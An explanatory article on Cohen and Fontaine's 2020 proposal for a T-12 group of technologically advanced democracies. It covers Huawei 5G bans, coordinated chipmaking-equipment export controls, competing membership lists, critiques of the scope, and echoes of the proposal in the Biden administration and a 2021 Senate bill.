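# The T-12: Cohen and Fontaine's proposal for uniting the techno-democracies

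## What Cohen and Fontaine proposed, and the problem it was meant to solve

The T-12 is a proposed informal group of twelve technologically advanced democracies. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine (2020), in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, wanted its members to coordinate their policies on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, telecommunications and other emerging technologies, so that China and other autocracies would not write the rules for these technologies. Foreign Affairs, an American journal of international relations, published the article online on 13 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, and in print in its November/December issue. No government founded the group.

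At the time, Cohen ran Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds technology for security problems such as online censorship and cyberattacks. He also spent four years on the State Department's policy-planning staff, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jared A. Cohen*. Fontaine was chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and had earlier advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, according to CNAS's *Richard Fontaine*. They used "techno-democracies" to mean countries with a top technology sector, an advanced economy and a commitment to liberal democracy.

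### Export controls, chips and standards

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. They can also cover goods made in other countries. In May 2020 the United States tightened its rules on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a supplier now needed an American licence to deliver to Huawei any item that Huawei had helped to design, if the item was made with machines derived from controlled US technology, wherever the factory was.

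Such a rule has force because of how chips are made. Typically one company designs a chip, another manufactures it in a fabrication plant (a "fab"), and others package and test it. The fab depends on very specialised machines, most of which come from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. A government that can stop the sale of those machines can hold back every later step. The basic case for controlling them jointly is that if the United States refuses a sale and a Dutch or Japanese competitor takes the order, the American firm loses a customer and the buyer still gets its fab.

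China's position in the semiconductor supply chain was weak in 2020. *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2020) estimated that China made about 3 percent of the world's semiconductors but consumed half. The Chinese government wanted domestic production to meet 70 percent of the country's demand by 2025.

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common requirement. Standards favour whoever sets them, because a company whose design becomes the standard already complies with it, while its rivals have to adapt. The Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* connects this advantage with American worries about Chinese influence in standards bodies. Cohen and Fontaine use "standards" more loosely, to include rules about what police and governments may do with a technology, which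 engineers in a standards body do not normally decide.

### The diagnosis

Cohen and Fontaine begin by arguing that by 2020 China had surpassed the United States in facial and voice recognition, 5G (the fifth generation of mobile networks), digital payments, quantum communications and commercial drones. They thought the United States still had an advantage in AI and semiconductor production but no overall strategy for using it. They give no measurements for these rankings, which are judgements made in 2020. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's best openly downloadable AI model trailed the best public closed models, which are American, by about three months.

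Cohen and Fontaine worried as much about where China sold its technology as about how good it was. CloudWalk, a Chinese AI company, was helping to develop a national facial recognition system in Zimbabwe. The Digital Silk Road, the technological side of China's Belt and Road construction programme, was bringing Chinese networks to markets where American firms hardly competed.

Cohen and Fontaine then claim that the autocracies act together. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China and Russia, had agreed to collaborate on information security, robotics and e-commerce. In the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, some of the same governments had backed standards that make unaccountable surveillance easier. This claim is the least supported part of the diagnosis, because Cohen and Fontaine do not name any standard adopted this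 way, and an agreement to collaborate on robotics may amount to very little.

The democracies, meanwhile, responded separately. Canada and France had worked together on an expert panel on AI policy and NATO was working on a cyber-deterrence doctrine, but nothing connected the two efforts. The best evidence is that largely the same governments had responded to Russia differently in other cases. Only the United States retaliated when Russia interfered in the American election of 2016, but the major democracies imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats together when Russia annexed Crimea and when it poisoned a former intelligence officer and his daughter in Britain.

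Cohen and Fontaine conclude that the democracies need one overarching forum for technology rather than more piecemeal arrangements. Their comparison does not fully support this conclusion. The democracies managed their joint responses to Russia without founding a new body, which suggests that a lack of agreement on how seriously to take election meddling hindered them more than the lack of a forum. The evidence supports the more modest claim that a forum might help governments reach such agreement.

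Others had reached much the same diagnosis. A month earlier, Axios' *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance* (2020) had described a plan by researchers in Europe, the United States and Japan for a "tech alliance". The researchers argued that democracies had not yet acted together on standards and infrastructure. CNAS, Fontaine's think tank, was one of the institutions behind the plan.

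### The Huawei example

Cohen and Fontaine's main example of disunity is the quarrel over Huawei's 5G equipment. Australia was the first to act against Huawei. The United States then banned the company's components from its own 5G network, barred American entities from doing business with it, and threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that adopted its products. Many governments resisted, pointing out that nobody else sold a complete network so cheaply. Manuel and colleagues estimated that Huawei was building networks as good as those of its European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, for 35 percent less.

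In the Atlantic Council's *The UK is forging a 5G club of democracies*, Justin Sherman described how ten leading democracies differed over Huawei's 5G equipment in mid-2020. The United States, Australia and Japan had acted against it. Britain kept it out of the sensitive core of the network and capped its share of the rest. France and Germany had allowed it, India had allowed it in trials, and Italy had no plans to exclude it. The South Korean government saw little security risk in the equipment and called the new American limits on chip sales to Huawei "unacceptable".

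On 14 July 2020, before the article appeared, the British government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by 2027. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, reported that the government had given in to pressure from the United States and from many members of its own party. Cohen and Fontaine do not mention the decision, which had already made their description of the United States as "relatively isolated" a little out of date.

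Other allies followed, each on its own timetable:

- Britain gave its ban legal force in 2022 by sending notices to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).
- Canada announced in May 2022 that it intended to ban Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) give the removal deadlines as June 2024 for 5G equipment and the end of 2027 for 4G.
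- Germany waited until July 2024. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2024) then announced contracts that oblige operators to take critical Huawei and ZTE components out of their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace critical functions of the two firms' network management systems by the end of 2029.

The European Union as a whole is still arguing over how to treat high-risk suppliers. It introduced a voluntary "toolbox" for 5G security in 2020, but member states applied it unevenly. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to deal with these suppliers (Euronews, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments have since asked for more flexibility than the draft's 36-month removal deadline allows. In December they reportedly dropped a provision for naming whole countries as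 cyber security risks because they feared economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, adds that regulators would keep the power to ban an individual company's equipment.

Britain, Canada and Germany all turned against Huawei without a T-12. They did talk to one another. The Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne on telecommunications security* (2022) refers to consultation with "our closest allies", which must have gone through existing channels. It is hard to know whether a standing group would have brought the change sooner. Cost and fear of Chinese retaliation held governments back. Meetings alone do not make a rival network cheaper, so the answer depends largely on what the group would have done.

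### The opening agenda

Cohen and Fontaine begin with sharing information, the least demanding task for members. Governments would update one another on the security of their supply chains, especially for semiconductors, and audit cross-border chains that contain Chinese components or software. They would also compare assessments of the risks of Chinese 5G, follow advances in quantum computing, and share ways to prevent intellectual property theft. A more ambitious version would add online propaganda, the integrity of academic research, and how autocratic regimes use technology against liberal democracy.

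On standards, Cohen and Fontaine appeal to first-mover advantage, since the countries and companies with the most advanced products can set guidelines for their use before anyone else does. Their test case is facial recognition. The Chinese government was using it to monitor Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang, and the authorities in Moscow were using it to link photographs with social media accounts. The democracies had no agreed rules for using it in criminal justice or for collecting the data behind it. The T-12 would explore how police might use it to secure large events and assist investigations, and would rule out social control and mass intimidation. But a camera system that secures a large event can also identify everyone at a demonstration, and Cohen and Fontaine leave open the difficult part of any such rule, which is who may search the images, for what offences, and with whose permission.

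Cohen and Fontaine expect members to disagree. For example, Europeans might object to the Israeli company NSO Group selling smartphone spyware to autocracies, and Americans might object to European privacy rules when they limit free expression. The group would give members a place to discuss their differences and narrow them.

Next, members would coordinate what they spend on research and on securing supply chains, and might run joint projects in quantum computing and cybersecurity. They could also commit money to countering the Digital Silk Road, including a joint fund to offer loans and loan guarantees to developing countries that want trusted 5G equipment. The fund addresses the Huawei problem more directly than anything else in the opening agenda because it deals with price. Cohen and Fontaine do not say how large it would be or who would pay for it. It also would not have helped Canada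 or Germany, whose operators faced the same price gap, because it was meant for developing countries.

The last of the opening functions is coordinating policy. This would include common export controls on cyber-surveillance tools, rules for using blockchain (a shared digital ledger) to verify supply chains, common standards for 3-D printing, and education and immigration policies to attract and keep technical talent. The list does not include controls on chipmaking equipment.

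### The later agenda

The export controls come in a second stage, when the group has grown. Cohen and Fontaine reason that the techno-democracies hold a significant lead over China in the machines and know-how for making chips, and could protect it by restricting exports together. They also propose an international consortium to move chip fabrication out of China and into a member country, with shared financing for the billions of dollars it would cost. If the 3 percent estimate from Manuel and colleagues was about right, China had little fabrication to move. Finally, they propose joint research on a new generation of microelectronics.

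In telecoms, the T-12 would back open radio access networks, or O-RAN. A radio access network connects phones to the operator's core network through antennas and base stations. Its components usually communicate over proprietary interfaces, so an operator that buys one vendor's antennas tends to buy the rest from the same vendor. With open interfaces, an operator could combine parts from several makers, and a smaller firm could enter the market with a single good component. The T-12 would support Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung through the change and start work on alternatives for 6G before anyone needed them. O-RAN would weaken Huawei's hold on the market, though it would not offer the convenience of a single supplier, which many operators liked about Huawei.

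Cohen and Fontaine also wanted a framework for a digital currency that would preserve the central role of the US dollar. China's central bank was testing its own digital currency, and they feared it would spread through Belt and Road countries. They argued that a dollar-based platform would speed up transfers between banks and make money laundering easier to track. Other members could share those benefits, but the main purpose was to protect the dollar, and it is not obvious why members that issue euros, yen or pounds should work for that.

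Finally, the T-12 would work on cyber deterrence, which means discouraging attacks by credibly threatening a damaging response. This is difficult because it is hard to prove who carried out an attack. Members would first agree on what behaviour is acceptable in cyberspace and what response would be proportionate. They would then share information and early warnings, attribute attacks jointly, and coordinate their response. This is a heavy commitment for an informal group with no mutual defence agreement.

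### What the proposal asks on AI

Cohen and Fontaine list AI first among the technologies that will decide the balance of power, yet they propose very little on it. They suggest that members could "investigate AI safety", which they include in a list of information to share, and build tools to detect deepfakes, which are fake images and videos generated by AI. The group could also work with NATO on AI security. They discuss facial recognition, another application of AI, most fully.

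Cohen and Fontaine do not define AI safety or say who would investigate it. They propose no tests for AI systems and no duties for the companies that build them. Their chip controls concern the means of manufacturing chips and do not mention the finished chips on which developers train AI. They also suggest that the T-12 might cautiously work with illiberal states on AI safety, so members could share research with each other and discuss the same research with China, but they do not say how members should decide what to pass on. Proposals in 2020 normally treated AI safety this briefly. Manuel and colleagues went only slightly further, proposing working groups in which governments, companies and academics would begin to define norms for the safe use of AI.

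### Earlier proposals

That paper, published in January 2020, proposed the closest forerunner of the T-12. Anja Manuel and her co-authors called it the "Tech 10", and its members would have been the T-12 countries without Finland and Sweden. They too wanted members to share information, coordinate export controls and pool research on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, but they put more stress on restraint than Cohen and Fontaine did. When the United States placed Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, the company lost Intel's chips and Google's Android system as well as the American 5G market. Manuel and her co-authors thought this went beyond national security and hurt American firms. They wanted "narrowly tailored" controls and continued cooperation with China on climate change and non-critical technologies.

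Keith Krach, a senior State Department official in 2020, has a similar plan on his website. *TD-10 (Technology-Democracies 10)* (2020) calls for ten to twelve like-minded countries to protect their technology and develop the next generation of it, and offers "TD-12" as an alternative name. The site dates the page to 1 May 2020. If that date is right, the idea of a group of about twelve countries was circulating near the US government months before Cohen and Fontaine published their proposal.

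The Times reported in late May 2020 that Boris Johnson's government wanted to form a "Democracy 10", or D10, bringing the G7 countries together with Australia, South Korea and India to find alternatives to Huawei. One option was to channel investment into existing telecoms companies in the ten countries, according to SecurityWeek's *Britain Pushing US to Form 5G Club of Nations*, and a Downing Street spokesman confirmed that Britain was talking to allies about new suppliers. Brattberg and Judah (2020), in *Forget the G-7, Build the D-10*, point out that the Atlantic Council had already promoted a D-10 for years and held regular working-level meetings of officials.

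Eight days after publishing the proposal, Fontaine himself mentioned the T-12 alongside the D10, the Trump administration's Clean Network initiative and Joe Biden's promise to convene a summit of democratic leaders, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). The D10 differed from the T-12 mainly in ambition. Brattberg and Judah wanted it to start with only 5G and critical supply chains, because the democracies all broadly agreed that they had a problem there that none could solve alone, and because a group with two tasks could start quickly. It could take up climate, corruption and human rights later. The T-12 would have started with four broad functions and a dozen technologies, and Feldstein soon objected in *How Should Democracies Confront China’s Digital Rise?* that a group with so wide an agenda might deliver on none of it.

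## Choosing the members, the form and the scope

### The members

Members had to be techno-democracies. Cohen and Fontaine named twelve and gave a short reason for each, but set no threshold for any of the three conditions: technology sector, economy and commitment to liberal democracy. They thought the United States probably still led the world in technology. Britain, France, Germany and Japan qualified because they had large economies and strong technology sectors. Australia, Canada and South Korea had smaller economies but were important in technology. Finland and Sweden were strong in telecoms and engineering, and India and Israel had flourishing technology and startup sectors with global reach.

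The group would grow to around 20 members within five years. Cohen and Fontaine suggested adding Italy and the Netherlands in Europe, Brazil and Chile in Latin America, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa. They also wanted Taiwan, though they expected its disputed statehood to require "creative diplomacy". These eight would bring the total to exactly 20, but the list does not seem to follow from the three conditions. Kenya and Nigeria did not have advanced economies in 2020, and the Netherlands met every condition but was not among the first 12 members. Cohen and Fontaine do not explain the order in which countries would join. They preferred to add European countries individually because, they argued, admitting the European Union itself would make the group too complex.

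Cohen soon endorsed a slightly different list. A working group that he convened with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote a memo on competition with China that was circulating in the Biden administration by January 2021. The Geneva Observer's *An ambitious US plan to confront China's tech dominance* quotes the memo's passage on the T-12, which despite the name lists thirteen countries, the original twelve plus the Netherlands. Eight months later, CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021) returned to the original twelve, so Dutch membership was apparently never settled.

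Fontaine's think tank and partner institutes in Berlin and Tokyo published the most detailed alternative eight days after the article. In *Common Code*, Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues (2020) proposed an alliance of ten voting countries and a non-voting EU, after holding three online workshops and sending a survey to more than 600 people. Their criteria for founding members were stricter than Cohen and Fontaine's. A founding member needed a large economy, existing defence and intelligence ties with the others, and broad capabilities across the important technologies, whereas the T-12 would accept excellence in one or two. *Common Code* therefore includes Finland and Sweden only as partners on telecoms, and Israel only as a partner on robotics and autonomous systems.

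| Country or body | T-12 article | Schmidt-Cohen memo | Common Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland, Sweden | Yes | Yes | Partners only |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | Partner only |
| India | Yes | Yes | Possible later member |
| Netherlands | Later | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Later | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | Later | No | Partner only |
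| European Union | No | No | Yes, without a vote |
| **Founding members** | **12** | **13** | **10 and the EU** |

India is the largest country on which the lists differ. Rasser and colleagues considered inviting it, but its tradition of nonalignment and some informal conversations with Indian officials in March 2020 suggested that it would decline. That evidence was thin and soon out of date. At the launch in October, according to CNAS's transcript, Rasser said that India was moving closer to the Quad, its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, and might now want to join from the start. His co-author Shin Oya said that India also hoped Japanese companies would move production there from China. Cohen and Fontaine include India without discussing whether it would accept.

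The proposals also differ on how large the group could become. Rasser thought ten to twelve members was the "sweet spot" for making decisions, and *Common Code* would admit a new country only if every founder agreed. Cohen and Fontaine dismiss the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had 37 members, as too large to break new ground on technology. They do not explain why a group of 20, with members as different as Finland and Nigeria, would avoid the same problem.

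Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected at the launch to how *Common Code* treated the EU, arguing that "peeling off individual EU member states" could weaken the bloc just when it needed to act as a geopolitical power. She also wanted shared democratic governance to bind the members, whereas *Common Code* selected them for their technological capacity. Rasser asked how a group could stay nimble with 27 more governments to satisfy. Schaake replied that EU countries already share many rules, and that a small, agile group might agree on everything but still lack the scale to influence the rest of the world.

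The Atlantic Council's *From the G7 to a D10* (2021) would give the EU a full place in the D-10, alongside the G7 countries, Australia and South Korea. This respects the EU's powers over its single market but leaves out the Dutch government, which is a problem for chip policy.

### The form

Cohen and Fontaine took their model from the G-7. In 1973 George Shultz, the US Treasury secretary, invited the finance ministers of France, Britain and West Germany to informal talks in the White House library. This "Library Group" quickly added Japan and became the G-5. Italy and then Canada joined later, making it the G-7. Russia also belonged for 16 years, when the group was called the G-8.

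The T-12 would likewise be an informal group of states, with no heavy secretariat and no mutual defence agreement. Cohen and Fontaine list past results to answer the familiar complaint that such summits produce only group photographs. They write that G-8 commitments after the attacks of September 2001 led to hardened cockpit doors, screening of containers at major ports and restrictions on exports of portable surface-to-air missiles. The G-8 also set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the G-20 committed to a $5 trillion stimulus during the financial crisis.

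These examples show that a group can achieve things without a treaty. They are less useful as evidence for a club of democracies, since Russia sat in the G-8 and both Russia and China sit in the G-20. The tasks were also easier to share. Every government wanted to stop hijackers, and a cockpit door costs all airlines roughly the same, whereas a ban on selling chip machinery costs a few companies in a few countries a great deal. The Library Group also began with the finance ministers of four governments and grew slowly, while the T-12 would begin with twelve governments and add eight more in five years.

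Cohen and Fontaine found none of the existing bodies suitable. The G-7 left out important technology leaders, the G-20 included illiberal states, and NATO was a military alliance focused on European security. Rasser and colleagues agreed that the G-7 was about the right size, but thought that adapting it would require new members and extensive restructuring, and would muddle its original purpose. The Atlantic Council preferred to build on the G-7 and wanted the resulting D-10 to be formal. But a senior Western diplomat told The Geneva Observer that the T-12 might "totally lack legitimacy" unless it was informal.

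The T-12 would involve companies from the start. Governments could invite executives to sessions on particular issues, or set up a permanent business council like the one that advises the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). Working groups of officials, companies, researchers and civil society would send recommendations to ministers. Cohen and Fontaine expect businesses to take part because they were going to rearrange their supply chains after the pandemic anyway, and coordination between governments would make this cheaper and less disruptive.

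That is a reasonable answer for a company moving a factory, but not for one about to lose its Chinese customers. Oya addressed this harder case at the *Common Code* launch, where he accepted that tighter controls would make business more difficult for some companies. But he pointed out that one country's sudden export controls already hurt companies elsewhere, so companies would gain something if governments coordinated.

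*Common Code* describes procedure in much more detail. Its alliance would also be informal, with no treaty, but a small permanent secretariat would organise meetings and follow up on decisions. Leaders and ministers would meet once a year to set the direction, and senior officials every quarter to set goals. Mid-level officials would meet as needed to guide the work, and temporary working groups of specialists would meet frequently to do most of it. Rasser estimated that the United States could get from the president's first phone calls to a first leaders' meeting in about a year.

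Each member would have one vote, and the alliance would act only by consensus. Rasser and colleagues feared that anything less would bring back the uncoordinated policies they wanted to replace. But consensus gives every member a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than forty countries agree on lists of military and dual-use goods for export control, also works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

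Ten friendly democracies would do better than that, but Italy could still block a measure on machines that no Italian firm makes. *Common Code* would partly remedy this by letting a few members start a project on their own once the alliance has matured, as APEC does with its "Pathfinder" initiatives. For export controls, it would make more sense to allow this from the start. Cohen and Fontaine do not say how the T-12 would make decisions.

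### The scope

Steven Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who had worked on democracy and human rights at the State Department, doubted that a group of this kind could do what its supporters wanted. He thought the agenda was too wide because officials lacked the time and resources to do a good job of both countering China and promoting democratic norms. If members mainly want to hold back China, he argued, they should build intelligence and security partnerships, protect chipmaking technology and agree on export controls. If they mainly want to advance democratic norms, they need diplomacy against the authoritarian technology that Chinese firms sell and against "cyber sovereignty", the Chinese government's doctrine that each state should control its own part of the internet.

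Cohen and Fontaine's best reply is that the T-12 would start with modest tasks and take on harder ones later. But they order the tasks by difficulty, and both aims are present from the start, so members would still have to choose between them. The choice also affects membership, because a ban on selling chip machinery needs only the few governments whose firms make it, while a rule on facial recognition becomes more effective with every country that adopts it. *Common Code* narrows the early agenda to four priorities, but these still include both equipment controls and surveillance norms.

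Feldstein then asks whether a small club can compete with China in the places where the competition is happening. A group of ten or twelve would exclude digital "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, which could help or hinder China's expansion in their regions. The article has a fairly good answer, because Kenya and Brazil are on its list of later members and its proposed loan fund would help developing countries buy trusted equipment. However, it names no country in Southeast Asia, and latecomers would join a group whose founders had already written the first rules. Cohen has since written about such countries at length in *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, where he expects the United States and China to court or thwart them as they compete to set the geopolitical rules.

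The objection about Europe is the most damaging to the T-12 as Cohen and Fontaine designed it. Feldstein points out that EU members had handed many of their powers over digital policy to the EU. The EU was preparing laws on online platforms and AI, some of which would be expensive for American companies, and a seat for France or Germany would not give the group much control over those laws. He also disputes the claim that democracies are disconnected from one another. He thinks the Europeans increasingly agreed among themselves and the real gap was between Europe and the United States, so repairing that relationship would be a simpler first step than founding a new body.

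Cohen and Fontaine foresaw disagreements over privacy and free expression, and wanted the T-12 to narrow them. Their only answer on legal powers is their remark about the EU's complexity. But Feldstein's point applies to some agenda items more than others. As Schaake explained at the *Common Code* launch, each EU country still makes its own decisions on national security. A T-12 without the EU would be much better equipped to discuss Huawei than to agree on data protection or rules for AI.

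Finally, Feldstein argues that the United States could not lead on technology policy before it had settled its own. Republicans and Democrats were arguing over whether platforms should be liable for what users post, whether social media companies were biased against conservatives, and whether firms such as Google had formed illegal monopolies. President Trump had tried to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat and pressed for TikTok's sale to an American company he favoured. Feldstein compares this to the Chinese government's methods.

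Cohen and Fontaine admit that Washington had "struggled to develop a coherent vision", but they don't say how it could develop one. Fontaine said at the launch that an alliance of tech democracies could take root whoever won the election, but this only addresses support for the group. Still, most of the quarrels Feldstein lists are about social media and competition law. There was more agreement on China. Axios' *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021) reported growing bipartisan support for separating some parts of the two countries' technology sectors. American politics was therefore a smaller obstacle to joint export controls than to joint rules for platforms.

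Feldstein would have preferred a less formal but broader coalition. The T-12 was already about as informal as a group can be, so the disagreement is about breadth, and the right breadth depends on the task.

### Who must agree to controls on chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment are a good test because the makers of the machines were publicly known before the article appeared. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, reported in April that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the world market, while China produced about 2 percent. The market was even more concentrated in photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sold machines that could mass-produce chips with transistors of 90 nanometres or less. ASML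 alone made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that manufacturers need to mass-produce the most advanced chips. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had identified lithography as a key constraint on Chinese chipmaking.

Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three governments together stopped selling China the equipment for chips at 45 nanometres and below, China's share of world manufacturing capacity would eventually fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. With capacity weighted towards more advanced chips, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent. If only one government refused to sell, the effect would be far smaller. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but could have been back in production in as little as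 a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The American government can act without its allies' consent. The kind of rule it used against Huawei can also stop a Japanese company from selling a chipmaking machine to China without an American licence, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* explains. But using such a rule against allied companies is coercion, and Cohen and Fontaine wanted the T-12 partly so that allies would feel like partners rather than pawns. A voluntary policy needs agreement from Washington, Tokyo and The Hague.

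On semiconductor export controls, the T-12 would have to work with the Dutch government rather than the EU, because the EU cannot require its members to control this technology. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 export control regulation allows each member to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government cited Article 9 when it introduced its own licence requirement for chipmaking equipment in June 2023, according to CSIS. Feldstein's argument about EU powers therefore does not hold for semiconductor controls.

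The original T-12 fails the test because it includes the United States and Japan but not the Netherlands, even though Cohen and Fontaine write that China wanted to reduce the semiconductor market share of American, Dutch and Japanese firms. The "Tech 10" that Manuel and her co-authors had proposed also leaves out the Dutch. The Atlantic Council's D-10 includes the EU but not the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports.

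Cohen and Fontaine may have left the Netherlands out of the T-12 because they put equipment controls in the later stage of their agenda, when the group would be growing and the Dutch could join. But they do not make Dutch membership a condition for starting on the controls, and their early agenda already included sharing information on the security of semiconductor supply chains, where the Dutch would have had a lot to contribute. The thirteen countries in the Schmidt-Cohen memo include all three equipment makers, and so do the members of *Common Code*, as Rasser and colleagues explicitly note.

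These three governments are enough to begin the controls, but probably not to make them last. Germany, South Korea and Taiwan also control important points in the chip supply chain, according to CSIS, and CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* adds the United Kingdom to the allies that matter most. Khan and Flynn also wanted the United States, Taiwan and South Korea to coordinate restrictions on selling finished chips to China's military and surveillance agencies, while still allowing sales for peaceful commercial use. All three lists in the table include Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None has Taiwan as a founding member, which is a serious gap for any policy on finished chips.

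Membership does not guarantee agreement either. The Dutch government had already shown it was willing to act in at least one case, when it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. Khan and Flynn thought wider controls would cost the equipment makers little in the long run, because demand for chips would move to factories elsewhere, which would buy the machines instead. But the companies have a lot to lose in the short run. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that China spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five leading toolmakers, all of them American, Japanese or Dutch, which was 39 percent of their combined revenue.

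*Common Code* proposes softening the loss through joint research and a shared consortium to build new fabs, and the T-12 article makes similar proposals. The three governments reached an arrangement on equipment in 2023 without either group. Each still runs its own controls, and TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, that would align those controls more closely.

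## The attempt to win adoption, and the case against a club of democracies

### The memo

When the article came out, Cohen and Fontaine were already working on the Schmidt-Cohen memo, "Asymmetric Competition", a longer document that would bring the T-12 proposal to the Biden administration. The memo's working group had first met in July 2020. Axios counted 15 participants, all writing in a private capacity. They included Fontaine, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI.

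The group called the competition asymmetric because it believed China played by different rules and gained from corporate espionage and a blurry line between state and business. It concluded that some separation of the two countries' technology sectors was "both inevitable and preferable". Many of its recommendations were domestic, such as a national centre for technology forecasting and easier immigration for skilled workers, and the T-12 was one of several international ones. The passage that The Geneva Observer quotes repeats the article's language, including the phrase "secretariat-laden", so the memo mostly shows Cohen and Fontaine bringing their own idea to a new audience, with 13 other people putting their names to it.

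The group also proposed three things to go with the T-12. In a "trust zone", countries that met a condition, such as not buying from Huawei, would share research and technology. An international technology finance corporation would help countries buy Western products instead of Chinese ones, much like the loan fund in the article. A permanent standards agency, modelled on bodies like the OECD, would be open to a broad range of countries. The agency would partly address Feldstein's complaint that a small club would leave out the countries where the competition is happening. The trust zones would still exclude some of those countries, though, because a government that had bought Huawei equipment could join the agency and still be shut out of the research.

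### From the article to the administration

At his Senate confirmation hearing for secretary of state on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden's inauguration, Antony Blinken said that the United States had a strong interest in "making sure the techno-democracies come together more effectively", so that they would shape the norms and rules for technology. David Ignatius quoted the remark in his Washington Post column *Of course Biden's a globalist* (2021).

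Blinken probably got the word "techno-democracies" from Cohen and Fontaine, directly or through colleagues. The Geneva Observer noticed the borrowed language at the time and pointed out that Kurt Campbell, who had co-founded Fontaine's think tank, now directed Indo-Pacific policy at the National Security Council. But Blinken's sentence didn't list members or propose a new body, and he could have wanted the techno-democracies to work together more without having any interest in a T-12.

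Press reports over the next few weeks tended to blur this distinction. *An Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, an early Washington Post column by Ignatius, reported that the White House and State Department were discussing such an alliance, with strong backing from Blinken and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Ignatius traced the concept to the article and listed its twelve countries, but the senior official he quoted described only the alliance's goal of setting rules and norms for technology. The Geneva Observer then wrote that Blinken and Sullivan backed the T-12 itself, without quoting either of them on it.

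On 1 March, The Japan Times also traced the administration's talk of "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies" to the article. Officials said it was too early to give details, but people familiar with Campbell's planning said he wanted to concentrate on a few key partners, such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Plans for the Quad also included chips. Cohen and Fontaine had put off including Taiwan, and the Quad has only four members, so at least part of the administration was already considering smaller groups, chosen for what their members could make.

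Blinken continued the theme in July, telling a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, that democracies "have to pass the tech test together". Peterson reported the remark in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*.

### The Democracy Technology Partnership Act

The clearest trace of the article is in a Senate bill. On 4 March 2021 Senator Mark Warner, with three other Democrats and four Republicans, introduced the *Democracy Technology Partnership Act* (2021), S.604. Cohen and Fontaine had singled out AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and next-generation telecommunications, and predicted that the countries deciding how people use them would be richer, better armed and more influential "for decades to come". The bill's first finding lists the same four technologies in the same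 order, with a similar prediction of economic, military and political strength "for decades" for those who shape their use. A later clause about autocratic regimes using technology to erode democracies closely matches a line in the article. Whoever drafted the bill almost certainly used the article, or a text that drew on it.

The bill would have created an International Technology Partnership Office in the State Department. A Senate-confirmed special ambassador would have led it, with staff from several agencies and directors from the Commerce and Treasury departments. The office would have built a partnership of democracies to work on AI, 5G, chip manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum computing, surveillance technology and fibre-optic cables. The bill filled a gap in the T-12 proposal, since Cohen and Fontaine had not said who in Washington would be responsible for it.

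It set criteria for partners but named no countries. A partner needed an advanced technology sector and a democratic government that respected rights, including privacy. It also needed either a record of trust or an expressed interest in working with the United States on defence and intelligence. "Political and economic unions" could take part, so the European Union was eligible. The ambassador would pursue common export controls from the beginning, as well as joint screening of foreign investment in sensitive companies.

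The ambassador could do all this through memoranda, trade agreements and existing organisations, and was to look for new ones only "as needed". The administration could therefore have carried out the whole Act without calling twelve governments to a meeting.

The bill also authorised $5 billion for a fund, open to contributions from partner governments, to support joint research and invest in technology in other countries. Cohen and Fontaine had not given a figure. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The sum was also modest compared with the $150 billion that the senators estimated the Chinese government planned to spend on its chip industry over ten years.

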